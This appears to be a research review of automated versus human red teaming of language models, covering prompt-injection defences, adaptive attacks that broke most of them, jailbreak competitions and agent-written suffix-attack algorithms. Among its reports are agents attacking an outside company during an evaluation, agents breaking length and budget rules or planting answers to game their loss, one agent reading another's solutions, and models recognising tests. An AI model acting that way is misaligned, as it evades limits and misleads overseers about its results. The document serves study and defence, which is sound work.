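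An agent that finds its own attack routes may find some that lead outside the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Anyone who runs an automated adversary therefore has to enforce limits on what it attacks.

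## What the cyber record predicts for attacks on AI systems

The cyber cases suggest the six predictions below about how AI agents will perform when they attack other AI systems. These predictions are inferences, since none of the cyber studies was designed to test them, and models may differ from networks and programs in ways that make the predictions fail. Each prediction therefore comes with a result that would count against it. Most of the predictions concern what usually happens, so a single exception would rarely be enough to count against one.

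### Six predictions

1. Automated adversaries will do best where someone has listed the possible moves and a program can check success. Incalmo's ready-made actions and attack graph raised Claude Sonnet 4's successes from three of 40 networks to 37. The need for listed moves already looks weaker, since GPT-6.2 Astra found its own routes through Zero Energy. It would count against the rest of the prediction if automated attackers, compared with skilled people, did as well at eliciting harmful advice as at stealing a planted password.

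2. They will miss attacks that their action model or harness leaves out. Human attackers captured 34 machines that MulVAL had marked as impossible to take over, every time through a vulnerability missing from its data. Suppose an automated attacker can only send chat messages, and people then attack the same system through uploaded files and web pages. If they rarely find anything new, the omission hardly mattered.

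3. Most of the attacks they find will be new instances or combinations of known ones. The unplanted flaws that turned up in the AI Cyber Challenge were of familiar kinds, such as buffer overflows. There are signs of the same limit in attacks on models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, note that some strategies discovered by people, such as putting a request in the past tense, do not arise naturally in automated attacks. The prediction would be in trouble if experts sorted successful attacks without knowing who or what had produced them, and put a large share into classes that nobody had described before.

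4. Reliability will decide results as much as technique. An ordinary fuzzer with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three of the AI Cyber Challenge if it had just kept running. The evidence would point the other way if removing timeouts, undelivered messages and crashed runs from comparisons of AI attack tools hardly changed the rankings.

5. Automated adversaries will exploit a faulty success check. This requires no intent, because a search that keeps whatever passes the check will also keep false successes. When two agents patched the flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, experts rejected 38 and 46 percent of the patches that had passed every automatic check. To test the prediction, researchers could train an attacker for a long time against an imperfect judge. It would fail if people confirmed as large a share of the attacker's successes at the end as at the start.

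6. Each further new flaw will cost more to find. Böhme and Falk's fuzzers needed exponentially more machines to keep finding flaws at a steady rate. It would count against this prediction if the same attacker, working on the same target, found twice as many distinct flaws each time it doubled its attempts. Switching to a different attacker would not be a fair test, since a new tool can find flaws that others have missed, as Mayhem did in objdump. Success rates can't settle the matter either, because many of the successes may come from one flaw.

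### One discipline or two

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming, citing a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber teams had exploited an AI component, and none of the AI teams reported scanning a system or analysing its ordinary vulnerabilities. But real attackers target the weakest part of a system, which may be the model or the software around it.

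Parts that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe system. Suitable controls can secure a system even when it is built from insecure parts. In the attack on the office platform Clawith, for example, the agent was fooled, but ordinary software that checked claims of approval could have stopped the leak.

Opponents of this view hold that AI and software are different in kind. They want separate reporting centres and reward programmes for AI flaws, and they worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not. This is a good argument for testing models and software together, but it gives less support to the six predictions, because automated search may be much better at finding one kind of flaw than the other, even if attackers are equally willing to use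 both.

A related criticism is that AI red teams look at models and neglect the systems around them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking and argues that teams should examine a system at every stage from conception to retirement, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, but the paper concedes that cybersecurity practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting.

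If they are right about the purpose of red teaming, automated adversaries can do only part of the job. A search can start only after somebody has chosen a target and a success check. CSET (2024) similarly argues that tools that automate prompting save time but can't determine which failures a tester should look for.

### Where algorithms have beaten people

Past experience gives conflicting evidence about how well automated search will work against models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) contrast three fields in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They argue that the best attacks in computer security have come mainly from human ingenuity, with software as an aid. The exceptions are fairly simple search problems, such as fuzzing and password cracking.

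Algorithms that needed little computation broke the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than any human could. The attacker wants to change a picture of a cat so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it a dog. For each pixel, the algorithm calculates whether a higher or lower value would increase the classifier's error. It shifts the pixel slightly in that direction, then repeats the process, without moving any pixel by more than a set limit, such as 8 on a scale of 255. The algorithms also had both advantages named in the first prediction, because the limit defined the allowed moves and a wrong label proved success.

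Researchers then tried similar methods on language models, with much less success. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts, and replacing one can change a model's behaviour unpredictably. There is also no formula for harm, so these algorithms usually optimize a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help. One well-known method, GCG, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues say that expert humans routinely did better through creative trial and error.

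Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *Position* that manual attacks still outperformed automated ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that automated attacks usually fell well short of complete success, even against undefended models, and concludes that tests based on such attacks overestimate robustness.

These papers describe attackers from 2025 or earlier, and their account of computer security is already dated, as the Zero Energy results show. But an agent attacking a network can run a command and immediately see what it has gained, while an agent attacking a language model often gets only a refusal, which may not show how close the attempt came.

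### Crashes and harms

A crash is usually easy to recognise, but whether a reply is harmful often depends on a policy and on who is reading. The organisers of a 2024 red-teaming event at the DEF CON conference defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, a document describing how the model and its safeguards should behave. CSET reports that judges still had to work through the weekend to assess every submission by hand.

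The test requests can be as debatable as the replies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a benchmark on which a jailbreak had apparently made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 break OpenAI's rules on political activity more than 80 percent of the time. They found that answering one of the benchmark's ten political requests would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Even a clearly harmful reply may reveal little. Rando and colleagues point out that a model has not shown a meaningful new vulnerability when it repeats a harmful passage because the user asked it to.

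*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested automated judges against human labels on more than 6,000 model responses. One widely used judge correctly classified 45 percent of one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58 percent of another's. Guessing would have been right half the time, because each set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The sets were unusually hard because they contained only responses that a different judge had flagged as harmful. That left out most of the obvious refusals, on which judges would presumably do better.

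Tests of agents can check actions directly, such as whether a prompt injection made an agent send an email, but programmed checks can be wrong too. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used checks that search for fixed patterns, and warns that they can miss an attack that reaches its goal in an unexpected way. They can also count an unfamiliar form of refusal as a success.

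### Answers that vary

An input that crashes a program usually crashes it again, but a language model's answers to the same input vary. Entrants at DEF CON in 2024 therefore had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

Two models with the same average attack success rate can differ greatly under repeated attack. Suppose one model always answers two of ten harmful requests and never answers the other eight, while another has a 20 percent chance of answering each of the ten on each try. Both have an average success rate of 20 percent per try. After 49 tries at each request, the first model has still answered only two requests, but the second has almost certainly answered all ten.

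Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they varied the randomness of two Llama 2 models. At most settings, about 20 percent of single tries succeeded. But the share of requests answered at least once in 49 tries rose as randomness increased, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

A test that produces a harmful reply can still be evidence that a model misbehaves less often. Kaur's calculations include two hypotheses, that a model responds harmfully to 1 percent of prompts or to half a percent. In 520 prompts, a tester would expect about five harmful replies under the first hypothesis and two or three under the second. If only one appears, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall to about a seventh of their previous value. The reply still proves that the model can produce such an output, just as a crash proves that a program has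 a bug.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Kaur notes that if it then follows the same strategy in every test, there is a limit to what testing can reveal, however many tests are run. Software rarely changes its behaviour when tested, although Rubeus's decoy flaws in the Cyber Grand Challenge relied on a similar trick.

### Flaws without a patch

A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing a few lines. Fixing the flaw planted in curl's header code, for example, took only a length check. But Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known flaws in AI models have no known fix.

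Experts consider Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, unpatchable in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to route internet traffic, is inherently insecure but too entrenched to replace. Engineers respond to such flaws by blocking the attacks they know about, making other attacks harder, and adding further layers of defence.

Flaws are also harder to count without a patch, so it is hard to test whether each new one takes more effort to find. If adding one length check stops two different crashes, both came from the same flaw, but there is no equally simple test of whether two differently worded jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability, but someone still has to decide which attacks belong to the same class.

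Developers can also retrain a model on the attacks that worked. Nasr and colleagues warn that this worked poorly for image classifiers, because those trained on a fixed set of attacks quickly failed against adaptive ones. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training kept searching for new attacks as the model changed, and then only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

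Retraining a model to resist certain attacks can affect its behaviour well beyond those attacks, so it may now fail tests it passed before. Researchers can keep an old version of curl and rerun an exploit on it years later, but Rando and colleagues note that developers often update closed models without saying so. When an attack stops working, outsiders may not know whether the developer fixed the weakness or only blocked that wording.

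### Attackers that resemble their targets

A fuzzer has little in common with the program it attacks, but an attacking model may have been trained on much the same text as its target. It may then fail to try the unusual inputs that the target handles badly. The similarity could also help the attacker predict how the target will respond.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how far models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to correct for this. The measure they started from is

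*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp),

where *c*_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, *c*_exp is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91 percent of questions, *k* is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, halfway between independent and identical errors.

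Their own version also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. Using it, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. These results come from question-and-answer benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges used to evaluate attacks share errors. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge's accuracy dropped sharply, in one case to 17 percent. Adding more judges of the same kind is therefore a weak safeguard against a faulty success check.

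Attack success also depends on how capable the attacker is relative to the target. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of models with four attack methods that imitate human red teamers. More capable attackers did better, but success fell sharply once the target outscored the attacker on a general benchmark. Four early Llama models resisted attacks better than their scores predicted. An automated judge decided which attacks had worked, so the exact success rates may be somewhat inaccurate. If the pattern holds, a tester who keeps using the same attacker will learn less from its failures as the targets improve.

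Panfilov and colleagues also had to use about 1,500 harmful examples to undo the attackers' safety training, because models with such training typically refuse to take part in red teaming. A tester who doesn't notice these refusals could wrongly conclude that the target is secure. Human attackers working on the same target can reveal both unnoticed refusals and shared blind spots.

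## Automated and human attackers against twelve language-model defences

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), an early test of one language model by another, Perez, Huang and colleagues had a model write half a million questions for a chatbot. A classifier flagged 3.7 percent of the chatbot's replies as offensive. Training the attacking model with reinforcement learning to draw offensive replies raised the rate to over 40 percent. But 78 percent of the questions then contained the word "invisible", because the attacking model had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

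Two later systems, PAIR and TAP, added search by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt in response to the target's answers. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added an agent that reads new research papers and turns them into attacks. The system succeeded on 28 percent of test cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4 percent for PAIR and 5 percent for TAP.

Developers mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one.

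### Four kinds of defence

Suppose an assistant reads an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files. The defences try to stop this, or the corresponding jailbreak, in four ways:

1. Prompting defences change the text around the email. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. RPO adds a prompt that an algorithm has optimised to block jailbreaks.
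2. Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) retrain the model on examples of attacks.
3. Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate classifier to block suspicious text.
4. Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the email, and treats a failure as a sign that the email contains instructions. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a request only to summarise what it has read. If the assistant tries to forward the files in both runs, the idea must have come from the email.

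### One loop, three algorithms

All the automated attacks repeatedly generate texts, score them, select the best and update how they generate new ones. The gradient attack uses the target's internal values to calculate which word changes bring the target closer to giving the desired reply. Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO and considered gradient attacks unreliable.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model makes five attempts in a row and sees the target's reply and a score after each. After 32 such sessions per attack, training adjusts the model so that it is more likely to produce high-scoring texts. The attacker also receives the section of the research paper that explains how the defence works.

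The evolutionary search keeps a varied pool of earlier attempts. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some of them and writes eight new versions, and another model rates the results from 1 to 10. The ratings let the search build on partial progress, as coverage feedback does in a fuzzer, although they are only a model's estimates.

People still did much of the adapting. The researchers wrote different scoring functions for different defences and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one.

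### From near zero to above 90 percent

Most of the defence papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows the adaptive attacks' results, mostly as the share of test scenarios in which an attack worked.

| Defence | Kind | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
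| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Search | 95% |

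The benchmarks and underlying models differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's.

PIGuard held up best among the filters, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 percent to 39 percent.

The choice of model mattered as much as the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios with no defence and in 47 to 81 percent with one, depending on the defence. A standard fixed attack never worked on the undefended GPT-5 Mini, so a developer who tested only with that attack would have missed the model's vulnerability to the search.

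Against MELON, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of the defence, because it happened to find texts that worked in the first run but not in the second. When the researchers explained MELON to the attacking model, it quickly learned to make its instruction conditional on the task, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

Other successful attacks presented the harmful step as a routine requirement of the user's task, or imitated system messages. The search also included encodings, other languages and unusual formats. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy new to the literature, though they looked only briefly.

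The researchers left out one important group of defences, in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. These designs suit fewer tasks, but they are a reason not to treat the twelve results as proof that every defence fails.

A later re-test also found lower success rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50 percent of the time on small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Averaged over all the defences tested on the smaller model, the best adaptive attack succeeded 42 percent of the time and the best fixed attack 22 percent, so adaptive attacks again did better, but by a much smaller margin.

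### Fooling the grader

The reinforcement-learning attacker also learned to exploit its scoring method. Against StruQ, its goal was to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of answering the user. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text, so the high score was almost no evidence about StruQ's security.

Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand for false successes of this kind. They warn that the classifiers many researchers use to detect harmful replies are also models that an attacker can fool. In the team's competition for human attackers, a program's mechanical checks of the agent's actions were sometimes wrong too, and human judges had to settle appeals.

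This supports the prediction that automated adversaries will exploit a faulty success check. It doesn't show how large the effect is, because the paper doesn't report how many apparent successes the manual check removed.

### Five hundred people and one search

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They attacked agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and messaging tasks. In 29 scenarios, people and the evolutionary search faced the same combination of model and defence. Together, the people broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69 percent).

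The conditions were far from equal:

| | People | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per scenario | Usually fewer than 500 | One run |
| Tries | Varied from person to person | Up to 800 |
| Knowledge of the defence | Not told that there might be one | Saw filters' verdicts and confidence scores |
| Feedback | The agent's reasoning and actions | The agent's outputs and a rating from 1 to 10 |
| Aim | Succeed with as short a text as possible | Succeed |

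The 100 percent figure is hard to interpret because it combines the attempts of many people. Small chances of success add up across people, as they do across repeated tries at a jailbreak, so many poor attackers together can have as high a success rate as one excellent attacker.

The search, by contrast, ran only once per scenario. Three independent runs per scenario would raise its success rate to 97 percent (1 − 0.31³) if its nine failures were due to chance, but would add nothing if those nine scenarios were beyond its ability. Nasr and colleagues report that results varied a lot between runs, so they expect restarts to help considerably. Longer runs would probably help less, since most runs levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

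A comparison with individuals is fairer, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This is too little data to say whether a skilled person beats the search, particularly as people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios and had less information about the defences.

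The comparison is more useful as a test of the search. People broke all 29 scenarios, so the scenarios serve as the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends. The search failed to break nine of them. By Kaur's formula, one failed run on a similar scenario would cut the odds that an attack exists to just under a third of their previous value. A failed run is therefore some evidence of safety, but far from an assurance of it.

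Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found a much larger human advantage in an earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They gave experienced red teamers 240 harmful requests and up to 30 minutes for each attempt. Against three open defences, the red teamers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

However, the people could hold a conversation, while the programs had to succeed with a single message. About 92 percent of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one message. Much of the gap may therefore exist because the programs' action model didn't include follow-up messages. Li and colleagues also urge caution about the comparison.

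### Where automation came out ahead

Automation did better on Crucible, a website where the security company Dreadnode sets hacking challenges. Most involve getting a language model to reveal a secret string, which the site can check automatically. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges. Users solved a challenge 69.5 percent of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts at it, compared with 47.6 percent when they worked only by hand.

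Users chose whether to automate, and only about 5 percent of user-challenge pairs involved any automation. People who can write an attack script and care enough to do so would probably have done better than average by hand too. In more than half of the automated pairs, the user also worked partly by hand.

The researchers' classification of sessions may have widened the gap. They had no direct record of who used a script, so they first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after three tries therefore counted as a manual failure. Quick successes also counted as manual, so the rule's overall effect is uncertain. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts and manual ones eight, so persistence could explain much of the advantage of automated sessions.

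Selection could also work the other way. Users may have kept automation for the harder challenges because a puzzle they could solve in five minutes wasn't worth writing a script for.

The kind of task mattered as well. In one challenge, which hid a table in a database that a chatbot could query, an automated session tried hundreds of variations on the same request and succeeded on the 614th, long after most people would have given up. In another, a person got the secret on the twelfth try by disguising the request as a guessing game. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) draws a similar contrast between people, who can use judgment to turn context into an attack strategy, and agents, which need detailed descriptions of attack methods but can work with any interface.

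Still, the Crucible results and those of Nasr and colleagues conflict less than they appear to, because the measures differ. Mulla and colleagues measured how often a typical user solved a challenge, while Nasr and colleagues measured whether anyone in a crowd could. By the crowd standard, automation's advantage on Crucible almost disappears. People working only by hand solved 28 of the 30 challenges between them, and users with some automation solved 29. The manual group was much larger, but so was the crowd in the AgentDojo competition.

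The two studies also tested different kinds of automation. On Crucible, people usually automated their attacks after studying the challenge themselves, whereas the evolutionary search looked for attacks without further human guidance once the researchers had set it up.

### The 2025 prompt injection competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest for human attackers in late 2025, with support from AI developers and the British and US governments' AI testing institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered using office tools, programming and operating a computer through its screen.

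An injection succeeded only if it made the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply hid it.

Only 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3 percent, but every model failed at least sometimes:

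| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |

These were the most and least vulnerable models by success per attempt. The second row leaves out four scenarios from a pilot round.

Success rates were considerably lower when the attack also had to hide the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 took it in about 2 percent of attempts and concealed it in roughly a quarter of those. The 16 and 2 percent figures are more relevant to a user who cares more about a stolen file than about who notices the theft.

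In other respects, the rules favoured the attackers. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and the organisers had asked for additional filters to be switched off. But attackers had only one message, so they could not build up an attack over several turns.

Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Many of them reused the same idea, so this does not necessarily contradict the prediction that each new flaw takes more effort to find. One participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks, all telling the agent that it was inside a simulation, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88 percent of all activity, so the results depend heavily on a small group.

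The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. As on AISI's cyber ranges, success against an easy target was poor evidence of success against a hard one. Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally broken.

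Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models, and OpenAI later used data from the competition in its work on GPT-Red. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists several more rounds up to August 2026.

### People and programs in late 2026

Some researchers now pool human and automated attacks instead of comparing them. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking it, at a cost of about $20,000, alongside a reinforcement-learning attacker and an agent. The team then replayed all the attacks found. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the defence cut the combined success rate from 98 to 10 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83 to 31 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. Unlike most of the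 twelve earlier defences, it substantially reduced adaptive attackers' success, but it does not protect against attacks that arrive as images.

By November 2026, the advantage seemed to be shifting from human attackers to automated ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from Gray Swan's contests now work less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The paper's automated attacker, a group of agents that share notes and compare their best attempts, could still reliably hijack models that had seemed robust. Giving the agents a more capable language model made every target significantly easier to break.

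This doesn't yet show that the agents are better than people. The figure of less than 1 percent comes from replaying attacks written for other models, and people who could adapt their attacks might do much better. The agents also had the easier goal of triggering an unrelated and usually harmless action. A model that refuses to send money to a stranger may still agree to record someone's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring.

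## Agents that write attack algorithms, and how new the attacks are

In most of the attacks on language models described so far, people designed the search and a program used it to find texts that worked. *Claudini* (2026) instead had coding agents read published attack algorithms, write new ones and test them, with no person choosing the next experiment. It also traced where the agents' ideas came from, which makes it a good test of the prediction that automated adversaries mostly find new instances and combinations of known attacks.

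### What the algorithms minimise

The algorithms belong to the same family as GCG. Each one looks for a suffix, a short string of tokens that the attacker adds to the input to get a chosen reply from the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁷⁵ possible 15-token suffixes. Most of the algorithms use gradients, so the attacker needs full access to the model.

If the chosen reply consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the loss for a suffix *x* is

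*L*(*x*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | input with *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model produces each token, given the input and the earlier tokens of the reply. If a reply has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. If the model is certain to give the reply, the loss is 0.

The paper appears to report the average loss per token. If so, a loss of 0.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 89 percent for each token, and a loss of 2.12 corresponds to 12 percent.

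### The research loop

The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6. It started with the code and results of 33 published methods and a script for testing new ones. It then repeated four steps:

1. Read the results so far and the code of earlier methods.
2. Propose a variant and write it as a Python program.
3. Run the program with a fixed suffix length and a fixed computing budget.
4. Read the resulting loss, record what to try next, and start again.

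For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a standard program that adjusts a method's numerical settings but can't change the method itself. They gave it 100 runs to tune each of the 25 best published methods. Claude's sixth version already had a lower loss than the best of those 2,500 runs.

### Results on new targets

| Target | Test | Best published method | Best agent-written method |
|---|---|---|---|
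| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 40 harmful queries | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 50 ordinary instructions | 82% | 100% |

The rates are shares of test cases in which the attack worked. The first target is an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and an attack worked if the model classified a harmful query as safe. In each of two runs, the agent developed an algorithm on a single query, and the researchers tested it on 40 others. The first run's algorithm succeeded 75 percent of the time. In the second run, the agent couldn't see the first run's findings and arrived at a different algorithm, which succeeded 80 percent of the time.

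The 80 percent figure is probably a little too favorable, because the paper reports the version from each run with the highest success rate on the test queries, and the published methods seem to have used their default settings.

The second comparison is fairer, because Optuna had tuned the method that reached 82 percent. It is also more surprising, because Meta-SecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, is trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text, and the agent never worked on this model or on prompt injection. The agent developed its algorithm on three small, unrelated models, where the task was to force replies of ten random tokens.

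However, the attack only had to make Meta-SecAlign print one chosen word. The algorithms also manipulated tokens directly, and some of the resulting strings may turn into different tokens when sent as ordinary text, so a real attacker might not be able to use them.

The agent's algorithms weren't better on every model, either. Averaged over five models, the best ones had a loss of 1.85 on new random replies, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. But on Llama 2, one of the models used in development, Claude's version 82 had a loss of 4.49, worse than plain GCG's 4.15.

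### The ancestry of version 82

Version 82 had the lowest training loss of Claude's legitimate algorithms on the random-reply task. It builds on two published techniques. ADC starts with a weighted mixture of tokens at each position in the suffix, adjusts the weights gradually, and narrows each mixture towards a single token. LSGM weakens the gradient that passes through certain layers of the model, so that the rest of the gradient has more influence on the search.

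| Version | What Claude did | Best loss, including tuned variants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combined GCG with several published techniques | 5.24 |
| 6 | Combined ADC with LSGM | 0.54 |
| 19 | Changed how ADC adds up the losses of parallel searches | 9.11 |
| 26 | Merged versions 6 and 19 | 0.12 (version 82) |

Version 19 did badly by itself, but Claude reused its one change, which was to add up the losses from ADC's parallel searches instead of averaging them. Changing the number of searches then no longer changed the size of each search's steps. According to the paper's appendix, adding and averaging are equivalent if the step size is rescaled to match. The best algorithm therefore combined two known techniques with better settings. Of the variants that Claude derived from version 26, 46 changed only the settings.

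Kimi K2.6, a different company's model, independently found the same combination of ADC and LSGM and did about equally well. The paper suggests that the combination may be a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape when a search got stuck. One version replaced tokens at random when a search stopped improving, but the best loss in that line was 0.37. Another algorithm, which contributed to the 80 percent result on the safeguard model, repeatedly changed its best suffix in a few places and searched again from there. Textbooks have described this general optimisation technique for over twenty years, so it was new only to this kind of attack. None of the agents' algorithms was a new class of attack.

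### How much the library mattered

The researchers also ran the agents with only GCG to start from. The agents could still use the internet, but nobody told them to look for published methods.

| Agent | Best loss with all 33 methods | Best loss with GCG and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Claude found one published improvement to GCG online and downloaded a small model to use with it. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings.

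The gap shows how much the agents depended on earlier work, but part of it reflects poor research habits, because a thorough literature search could have found many of the missing methods. Claude's loss of 2.12 is also respectable, since the strongest published method had a loss of 3.78 with default settings and 1.70 after tuning.

The *Claudini* team suspects that its setup, rather than an inherent limit on agents, explains the shortage of new ideas. Every experiment in the loop was a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher would look at a search halfway through, work out why it had stalled, and try ideas too rough to test in full. The team therefore regards its results as a lower bound on what agents can do. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't try a more flexible setup.

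### Cheating on the loss

The agents also exploited the success check, which fits the fifth prediction. In the first run against the safeguard model, Claude had run out of legitimate improvements by about version 95. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. It also began each run with the best suffix from the previous one, which got around the computing budget. These tricks cut the training loss from about 1.2 to 0.03 but didn't help on new queries.

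GPT-5.5 took a subtler shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix was longer than the random reply, so GPT-5.5's program could put the reply in the starting suffix, and the target model only had to repeat it. Testing on new random replies didn't expose the shortcut, because its loss of 0.04 was lower than that of any real algorithm. But against Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than the best tuned published method. New examples of the same task can reveal overfitting, but it may take a different task to reveal that an algorithm exploits a quirk of the test.

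In another run, GPT-5.5 discovered that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

### Research code and exercise code

An earlier benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), tested whether agents could break 75 published defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 used code from real research projects, and 24 came from a self-study course that had rewritten defences to be easy to analyse. An agent broke a defence if its slight changes to 1,000 images reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

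| Share of defences broken | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise-style (24) | 75% | 54% |
| Real research code (51) | 13% | 21% |

A different model did best in each row, so success on exercises did not predict which model would do better on real code.

The agents failed mostly at engineering. They had to attack each defence in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a suitable form, calculated usable gradients for 22, took one step along the gradient for 13, and took many steps for 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks.

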